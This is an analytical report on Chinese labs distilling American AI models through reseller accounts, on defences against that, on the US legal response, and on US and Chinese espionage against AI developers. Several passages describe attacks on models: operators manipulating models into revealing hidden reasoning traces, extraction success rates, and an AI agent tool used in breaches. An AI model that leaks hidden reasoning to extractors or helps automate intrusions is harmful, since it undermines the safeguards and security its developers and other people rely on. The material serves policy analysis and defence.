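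A teacher model can also clean text the developer already has by picking out duplicates, errors and weak material. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this rather benign sort, in which a lab uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

The fourth use is grading during reinforcement learning. The student model generates its own attempts, and the developer has the teacher model score them. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether a student has translated a large program into another language without losing any features takes a very capable model.

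Distillation does not give a developer the teacher's weights or architecture. It also does not supply the training infrastructure, such as the chips, the software that runs reinforcement learning across thousands of them, and the collections of automatically checked practice tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the student's gain depends on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has to train on them. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over, so a student could learn hacking skills from a model that would refuse to help with hacking.

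Distillation also cannot begin until the provider sells access to a model, whereas a spy might steal one that the lab uses only internally. Distillation can therefore shorten a lead in released models but has little effect on a lead in unreleased ones. Its theft lag varies by skill, because the student model learns some of the teacher's skills better than others.

### Sixteen million exchanges, then two hundred million

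Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It had found three Chinese labs holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert converted the exchanges into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which gives 150 to 400 billion in total. The same assumption gives these figures for each lab:

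| Lab | Exchanges | Tokens, roughly | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The split among the labs matters because DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. CNAS puts the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens and concludes that the total extracted volume would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three labs. That is roughly right for MiniMax, but DeepSeek's share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning data.

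None of the three could buy access to Claude openly, because Anthropic does not sell it in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. They bought it through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and mix them with other customers' traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Most of the resellers' customers are ordinary Chinese users who want a product they cannot otherwise get, so the resellers would exist even without distillation.

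Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports chip export controls, which it believes the findings justify. Other American companies have made similar reports. According to CNAS, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, though it did not name those responsible, and OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" in a memo to Congress.

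Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start collecting data within a day of a release, and most of the delay comes from filtering the data and training on it.

Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, between May and July, to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports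 that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If about that many accounts produced all 151 million exchanges, each averaged some 43,000, compared with fewer than 700 in the February figures.

On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation since early July to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

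### The September advisory and its dates

The American government made the accusation official in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and wrote that the firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not allege that the state had ordered the campaigns, but they concluded that distillation forms the core of these firms' development strategy.

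In the section on DeepSeek, the agencies say that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
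| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025.

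More charitably, "R1 and V3" could refer to families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for new versions until that December, so answers from Claude 3.7 could have gone into the later R1 and answers from GPT-5 into a later V3. But the agencies also say that the distillation took place by mid-2025, and at least three of the listed models came out after that, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

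The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the most likely teacher of the original R1. It was the first prominent reasoning model. A preview came out in September 2024, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates the full release to 17 December 2024, about a month before R1. After R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces from its models, which at that time can only have meant the o1 family. The release dates are consistent with that accusation, but the agencies made a different one.

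The entry for Moonshot is also odd in places. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, and names Claude Fable 5 as a significant source for Kimi K3. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 by 10 June 2026. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from it two days later, for about three weeks, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Based on this timing, Lambert judged in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher. Moonshot may still have collected data from Fable 5, since Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but that data could have reached only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

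The advisory supports the claim that six Chinese firms have collected American models' answers on a large scale and used them in training. It does not show that the R1 of January 2025 came from the models on the list, or that distillation is the core of what these firms do. The agencies infer the latter from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but weak evidence of how much of a model's ability came from distillation. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's tokens from Claude amount to less than 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it reported pre-training V3. That comparison understates distillation's contribution, because a token of good fine-tuning data improves a model far more than a token of web text. The agencies may also have evidence that they cannot publish.

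The Chinese government responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reported on 18 September in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Yet in July, Chinese officials had discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the American government of a similar double standard for calling it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on American models' answers.

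### How much the student gains

CNAS argues that distillation must work because competent firms in a highly competitive market put so much effort into it. Otherwise, they would be making "a remarkable strategic error". CNAS adds that a Fudan University researcher has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. Few firms in China sell expert-written training data, according to CNAS, so Chinese labs must get it elsewhere.

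The inference shows that distillation is worth more to these firms than the money and effort it takes, which may be small. Lambert notes that getting around a ban on an American service is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and that a lab can pay as it goes. Distillation could therefore be well worth doing and still contribute little to the final model.

CNAS admits that nobody has directly measured the gain from distillation. To do so, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because Chinese labs concentrated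 on the skills that earn money. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert adds that distilled data often pass through several stages of processing, which obscures how much the original teacher model contributed.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the volume Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, an open American model that he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and he considers ten times that amount reasonable. Even so, he does not regard distillation as a crucial factor in Chinese labs' abilities. Using another model's answers is a research problem in itself, and they sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

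Both Lambert and Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, think that reinforcement learning limits what distillation can do. During reinforcement learning, the student model must learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts do not show where the student goes wrong. In their view, distilled answers give the student a start, but the lab still has to do the long and expensive reinforcement learning itself.

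An example with invented numbers shows how much starting from distilled examples can help. Suppose a student model has one chance in a thousand of solving a hard problem. In 64 attempts it succeeds at least once only about 6% of the time, so the training usually has no correct solution to reinforce. If distilled examples raise its chance to one in twenty, it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. Without a teacher, the lab would need about 3,300 attempts, some fifty times as many, to reach the same 96%.

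This is why Millidge doubts that cutting off American models would slow Chinese labs much. They could sample more attempts and train on the successes, or hire Chinese experts to write solutions, as American labs do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples of reasoning. That model was less efficient to train and a little erratic, but it worked. Millidge's alternatives all require money or computing power, though, and Chinese labs are short of computing power, so losing access could slow them more than he expects.

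Researchers have run controlled experiments on distillation, though with models much smaller than those in dispute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines student models trained on the full reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. These results may overstate what distillation from American models can achieve, because DeepSeek publishes R1's reasoning and American labs hide theirs. The student models may also do better on familiar tests than in general use.

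The experiments in *The Distillation Game* (2026) used commercial American models as teachers and a small Llama model as the student. Before training, the student solved under 1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3%, while training on the teachers' traces raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11% after training on final answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on traces. The traces taught the student to work through simple problems but helped little with difficult ones. Because the student started near zero on school arithmetic, these results are also a poor guide to how much traces would help Kimi K3.

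Stronger students may gain less from distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that matching a teacher's probabilities, the original form of distillation, added 4.3 points on a test of olympiad problems for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 1.7 billion. The larger student could more often continue a correct line of reasoning by itself, so the teacher added less. This is consistent with Lambert's view that distillation matters less as labs put more into reinforcement learning, though both students are very small.

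*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) points the other way. During reinforcement learning, a student model could send questions to an outside teacher without seeing its internal workings. Tested alone afterward, the student succeeded on 59.8% of tasks, compared with 55.4% when it had merely imitated the teacher's answers and 52.1% when its own earlier successes had replaced the teacher's help. So a teacher can help after the start of training, as long as the student also learns from its own attempts. Lambert's reply to an earlier version of this idea was that no Chinese lab could afford to use a model as expensive as Fable throughout reinforcement learning, but prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly.

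Distillation probably has a moderate effect that varies by skill. Lambert expects it to help most in areas that are new to a lab, such as a physics test on which American models are far ahead, because a first batch of good answers saves a great deal of searching. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and nobody knows how much longer that gap would be without distillation.

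### Why the flow runs from America to China

American labs have little reason to run such campaigns against Chinese models. A lab distils to acquire skills its own model lacks, and so far American models have had more skills worth copying. This is only a rule of thumb, because Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller model often works better. A Chinese model could therefore be a useful teacher in some fields even if it is not the best model in any of them.

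An American lab could also distil a Chinese model more thoroughly than a Chinese lab could distil an American one. With the weights of Kimi K3 on its own machines, it could record the full reasoning and the probability of every possible token, and nobody could close its account. Since Moonshot gave the weights away, this would count as voluntary release, not leakage.

American companies are vulnerable to distillation because they make their money by selling their models' answers. Even if a lab secured its weights perfectly, competitors could still copy its models' capabilities by training on those answers. The lab could prevent most of this by offering its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert does not expect any leading lab to stop selling API access to other companies.

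If China took the lead, distillation could therefore reverse direction, with American companies buying access to Chinese models and learning from them. Alibaba and ByteDance already sell access to closed models abroad, and the Chinese government's October draft left such sales outside its export controls. However, Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the best models in July, and because the government can tell its companies whom to serve, it could cut off access faster than the American government has managed to. It could not easily stop resellers, who have kept Claude available in China even though Anthropic does not sell it there.

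Once Moonshot has distilled the capabilities of American models into Kimi and published the weights, every other Chinese lab can distil from Kimi without using an American service. Blocking five out of six firms from American services would therefore achieve less than it seems if the sixth publishes its weights.

### Making answers less useful

Providers look for distillers by examining what customers ask, who they appear to be, where their requests come from and how they use their accounts over time. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Resellers can disguise everything except the prompts, which the model has to process. The developer may not see even the prompts, though. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon handles the request and promises not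 to share it with the developer.

Providers also ban accounts and check identities. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been closing thousands or tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. Anthropic has tightened checks on the types of account that distillers had exploited most often, which were those for students, security researchers and start-ups. Bans raise costs, but resellers plan for them. CNAS found one reseller that lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses.

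Hiding the reasoning makes the data less useful for training student models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports that students trained on exact reasoning traces did better on security tasks than students trained on summaries. OpenAI also measured how often attackers could extract hidden reasoning, and O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that their success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

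Anthropic reported a similar improvement in October. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest, measured in extracted reasoning tokens, by 90 to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). One method stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Because the campaigns had grown so much, a 90% cut to the nearly 200 million exchanges in the September report would still leave about 20 million, more than Anthropic disclosed in February. A 99% cut would leave about 2 million.

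These percentages also overstate how much hiding a model's reasoning protects it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that student models could use summaries and answers to recover much of the benefit of the hidden reasoning after further training. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale describes this practice as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

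As another defence, the American agencies recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this idea. Its method lets the teacher model reason well, then rewrites the trace so that student models learn less from it. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten traces. Telling the teacher to write misleading traces had little effect, and students stayed within 3% of the accuracy they reached with clean ones.

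Honest customers may receive altered answers by mistake and never find out. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows how this might happen. The company said that the model would be less helpful to people developing competing models, and that they would not be told (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but said that its interventions against distillation itself would be visible.

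Since distillers spread their requests over several providers, each provider sees only a fragment of a campaign. Companies could match the fragments by sharing suspicious patterns, and CNAS proposes that the Frontier Model Forum run this exchange in real time. But companies worry that cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law, and that sharing customer records might break the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. CNAS wants the government to state in writing that companies may share patterns that reveal nothing about the content of customers' messages.

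### The legal gap and the Model Theft Act

American law does not clearly treat distillation as theft. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House's science office concluded in April 2026 that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are inadequate for large-scale distillation. A distiller who uses an account to ask questions has not broken into anything, and the provider sends the answers voluntarily. Usually the distiller has only breached the terms of service, which are a private contract. The reseller trade probably does involve crimes, such as fraud with false credentials, but the resellers are mostly abroad and can reopen under another name.

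The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List. But an American lab could legally keep serving a listed company, because the department does not count answering queries over the internet as exporting a controlled item. CNAS recommends the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over such services, and an emergency presidential order in the meantime. Zhou found that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had not listed any Chinese company over distillation.

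The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the State Department to identify the companies responsible and publish their names. Officials would then have to decide whether to put them on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. Critics quoted by 何 object that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which AI companies can change at will. They also think it would let the government name offenders based only on AI companies' claims. They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add explicit protection for safety research and open-source AI.

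The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. Kimi K3's release in July gave the debate new urgency. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved arguments into a single news cycle. OpenAI joined the calls for legislation in November. Congress had still not passed the bill by the middle of that month, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

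## How far the United States can see into and copy from Chinese developers

Companies that sell access to American models have logs of Chinese labs distilling them, but no company publishes figures on what American spies take from Chinese labs, if they take anything. The evidence on leakage out of China is therefore older and thinner, and most of it concerns technologies other than AI. It also tends not to distinguish between three abilities an agency may have: breaking into a developer's network, learning from what it finds there how good the developer's models are and what is coming next, and taking out enough for its own country's developers to run or rebuild a model. Only the third shortens the theft lag for Chinese models.

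Copying a large model requires moving far more data than reading its developer's email. China's October draft on technology exports set one of its thresholds at 2 trillion parameters. A model of that size fills 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An intruder sending data out at one megabit per second to avoid notice would need about six months to copy it. Five gigabytes of an executive's email would take eleven hours at the same speed. The email might reveal test scores, launch dates and problems with a training run, but it would not contain the model itself.

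A copy must also reach someone who can use it. If the National Security Agency (NSA) ran a stolen Chinese model on its own computers, the government could use it for hacking or analysis, but American labs would gain nothing unless the agency passed it on.

### Huawei and later Chinese accusations

In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. They relied on agency documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The operation dated from around 2009 and 2010. It collected internal email and, according to Der Spiegel, the source code of some Huawei products. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military, and how to break into Huawei equipment in other countries. A White House spokeswoman replied that the United States does not give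 intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive.

This is the best evidence of American capacity because it comes from the NSA's own files rather than from an accusation by the victim. Source code is also close to what someone copying a product would want. But the NSA wanted it to find flaws, and nobody has shown that any of it reached an American competitor.

Later cases rest on Chinese accusations. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. They published descriptions of the tools, a list of relay computers in other countries and an analysis of the intruders' working hours. Many of the tools matched ones that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked from the NSA. The match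 is reasonable evidence that the tools came from the NSA, though others could have used them after the leak. The accusers said the agency had taken more than 140 gigabytes in total from Chinese targets, about a fourteenth of the size of a 2-terabyte model.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said the intruders began with a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of phone. A technical report listed 42 tools allegedly used. The alleged aim was to prepare for sabotage, which requires access but no copying. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman complaining that the United States has never responded.

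An accusation from December 2024 comes closer to commercial theft. China's national computer emergency team said that a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from an unnamed materials research institute and an unnamed company working on energy and digital technology.

### NightEagle and Chinese language models

The closest thing to a public case involving AI developers comes from QiAnXin, a Chinese security company. According to Risky Bulletin's *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*, its researchers described a hacking group they call NightEagle at a conference in Malaysia in July 2025, then posted a technical report. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays in its targets' networks for a long time.) Daily Security Review's *NightEagle APT Group Exploits Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day* quotes the researchers as listing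 AI and large language models among the group's targets, along with chips, quantum technology and the military industry. The group exploited Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, to obtain a key that let it read any mailbox at the victim organisation.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that QiAnXin placed the group in North America because the attacks took place between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time, which in summer is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in New York. Those hours would also suit an intruder from anywhere, because the fewest people are at work in Beijing then. QiAnXin did not attribute the attacks to a specific agency.

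An unnamed expert told Feng in August 2026 that NightEagle had stolen email from one victim for nearly a year. The expert also said that after China's large-model industry took off, NightEagle began sustained attacks on sectors that deploy such models. These sectors use the models and may hold nothing a rival lab would want.

If QiAnXin is right on every point, someone in North America has been reading the email of Chinese AI organisations since 2023. That would reveal much about their plans and perhaps some algorithmic secrets, since engineers explain methods to one another by email. However, these accounts describe only the theft of messages, not model weights.

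### Surprise in Washington

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 caught the American intelligence community off guard, according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025), reprinted from The Economist. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that just over a week after the release, he was still asking whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. Someone had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying. Warner's post gives him access to classified briefings, yet by then anyone could have downloaded R1 and tested it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition.

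DeepSeek was not very secret before its R1 model surprised the United States. Tim Fist told the House science committee in April 2025 that DeepSeek had published its research and that people knew it relied on American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, adds that Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The piece attributes the intelligence failure to priorities, since most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats. China's reported curbs on AI researchers' travel began only after R1 came out, so they cannot explain the surprise.

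Fist compares the episode to 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington had expected. Secrecy probably mattered more in Huawei's case, because chip factories do not publish their methods as DeepSeek did. In an earlier case, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed the first weeks of COVID-19 and found little sign that US intelligence agencies' most advanced secret collection had given policymakers anything valuable, according to Fortune (2023).

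More surprises followed DeepSeek. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that China and Japan had drawn closer to the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. Chinese secrecy cannot fully explain why the agencies were surprised, because Japan is an ally and does not hold its researchers' passports. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models that they keep private. A government that cannot rule this out may misjudge when to threaten its rival and when to hold back.

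*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported the September advisory on distillation. Most of the advisory's detail could have come from American companies' logs, without any access to a Chinese network, and the confused dates in its section on DeepSeek make an informant inside that company unlikely. The advisory therefore may not show that the United States has a better view of Chinese developers.

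### Lost agents, domestic equipment and the Artex breaches

The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources in China between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed them or China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with them. In 2023 the agency's director, William Burns, said it had made progress in rebuilding its network. It isn't publicly known whether that network includes anyone at an AI lab. Travel restrictions and counter-espionage law make people at these labs harder to meet.

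Chinese organisations are also replacing foreign equipment and software. In two of the Chinese accusations, the intruders came in through foreign products, Microsoft's email server and a foreign phone, and domestic replacements would close those routes. They would also put more data beyond the reach of American law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies compel American providers to help them spy on foreigners abroad. Congress let it expire on 14 June 2026, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, but Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that a renewal in March keeps the power in force until March 2027. That power is of little use against a lab that keeps its email on Chinese servers. However, the NSA got into Huawei even though Huawei's equipment was domestic.

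On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported intrusions in the opposite direction. American officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Some officials and experts thought such hackers had probably also reached the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a police database, and the Agriculture Department. Constantin (2026) notes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the significance of the breaches was unclear. China usually denies such allegations. The White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

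These breaches are evidence of how well American agencies protect their own systems, not of how well they spy, but they could still reduce what the United States sees. An unclassified system should not contain agents' names, but its contents might show which Chinese companies American analysts are following, and so which companies need to be more careful.

The hackers' tool, Artex, may matter more. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for cyber defence, and hackers adapted it. It uses AI agents, running on whatever outside model the user supplies, to try known, unpatched flaws on many targets in quick succession. American agencies can automate break-ins too, so it should become easier for both countries to get into each other's systems. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber firm Twenty, says this speed sacrifices stealth and depth. Stealing email may not require much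 of either, but removing terabytes of weights over several months requires both.

### The rule against stealing for companies

American policy allows spying on foreign companies but restricts the reasons for it. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, allowed agencies to use signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data collected from networks) to obtain foreign trade secrets only when the national security of the United States or a friendly country required it. It prohibited them from doing so to give American companies a commercial advantage.

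The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) cancelled most of PPD-28, including the section on trade secrets. That section's rule now depends on the White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), which restated it in nearly the same words on the same day, 7 October 2022.

The order appears to be still in force, though the evidence is indirect. The agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States relies on the order's safeguards. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials said in November 2026 that they were confident the agreement remained valid. They could hardly have said so if the order were no longer in force.

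Whether the national-security exception covers model weights depends on what the agency intends to do with them. No published ruling has settled the question.

| Purpose of taking the weights | Likely position under the 2022 order |
|---|---|
| Test whether the model can hack or help design weapons | Within the exception |
| Run the model for military or intelligence work | Probably within the exception |
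| Give it to an American lab for a defence project | Unclear |
| Give it to American labs so that they can compete | Against the rule |

The third row is the hard case because a lab that received a stolen model for defence work would learn things that helped its commercial products, and the order regulates the purpose of collection but not its side effects. Officials who believe that losing the AI race would endanger the country could describe almost any help to a lab as national security. The president can also add to the list of legitimate objectives and keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

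The order also tells agencies to prefer public sources where feasible, so for an open-weight model they should download the file. It covers only signals intelligence, so it would not apply if the CIA recruited an engineer who carried out a hard drive, though other rules might.

Even with permission, it would be awkward for the government to pass a stolen model on to American labs. If it gave the model to one lab, that lab's competitors would have reason to object. If it gave the model to every lab, hundreds of engineers would know about the theft, including many who are not American citizens.

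China has made a similar promise. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. On paper, the two countries differ because the United States has a public order that binds its agencies and provides for oversight, and China has published nothing comparable. The order has required the United States to give up little so far, because American companies have mostly been ahead in the technologies most worth stealing. It is not yet known whether the United States would keep to it if China led in AI.

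### Unable to copy, or without a reason

No American theft of a Chinese model is publicly known. The United States may have been able to copy Chinese models but had no reason to, China's closure may have made copying too hard, or a theft may have gone undiscovered. The absence of known cases is consistent with all three explanations.

For open-weight models, the first explanation is clearly better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that these models are already widely used across the American economy, and American labs have stronger models of their own. For Alibaba's and ByteDance's closed models, and for models that Chinese labs use only internally, it is unclear from the evidence which explanation is better. The Huawei case shows that the NSA could once get deep inside a well-defended Chinese company. The DeepSeek case shows that the agencies were paying too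 little attention to AI, so they probably had not prepared to copy it.

Better evidence of US insight into Chinese developers would be fairly easy to collect. Before each major closed Chinese release, the agencies could record when they expect it and how well they think the model will score. The congressional intelligence committees could later compare these forecasts with the results, and with forecasts by outsiders who used only public information. If the agencies did no better than the outsiders despite several years of serious effort, closure would be the likely reason. If they had made little effort, the comparison would not show how hard Chinese labs are to penetrate.

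Evidence of copying would have to come from other sources, such as leaked documents, as it did for Huawei. Comparing weights could also reveal copying, because a model built on stolen weights usually keeps measurable similarities to the original, while models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights. A Chinese developer could check an American open-weight model this way, but not the closed models where a stolen copy would most likely end up. The clearest test would come if China stopped publishing its best models while they were ahead. American agencies would then have a strong reason to steal them, and how quickly American developers caught up would give a first rough estimate of the Chinese theft lag, though some of their progress would be their own work.

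## What the public record of AI technology theft shows and what it misses

American prosecutors, companies and agencies have described dozens of thefts of technology for Chinese firms or the Chinese state. The public record of American thefts from China is much shorter and consists mostly of Chinese accusations. Anyone who simply counted cases would conclude that technology leaks almost entirely one way. But a theft enters the count only if the victim notices it, somebody works out who did it, and somebody decides to make it public. For each direction:

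public cases = thefts × P(detected) × P(attributed) × P(disclosed)

Each P is the share of thefts that pass that step, among those that passed the step before. Because these shares are multiplied together, modest differences at each step can produce a large difference overall. If a theft from an American company is twice as likely to pass each of the three steps as a theft from a Chinese one, it is eight times as likely to become public.

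### From theft to announcement

Detection depends partly on how a developer shares its technology. Anthropic could find Chinese distillers in its logs because they had to send their questions to Claude. When an American company downloads Kimi K3 and trains a model on its answers, Moonshot has no record of it. Such training is not leakage, but the difference in records affects public perceptions. American companies can publish counts of Chinese distillation, while nobody in China could compile the opposite figure, because Chinese companies have such logs only for models they host themselves.

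Attributing thefts takes investigators, and the United States has assigned many to cases involving China. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, as saying in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. The FBI was opening a new case about every 12 hours. Investigators in China have to identify American agencies that are very good at hiding their work. QiAnXin, for example, could trace the NightEagle hackers only to a continent.

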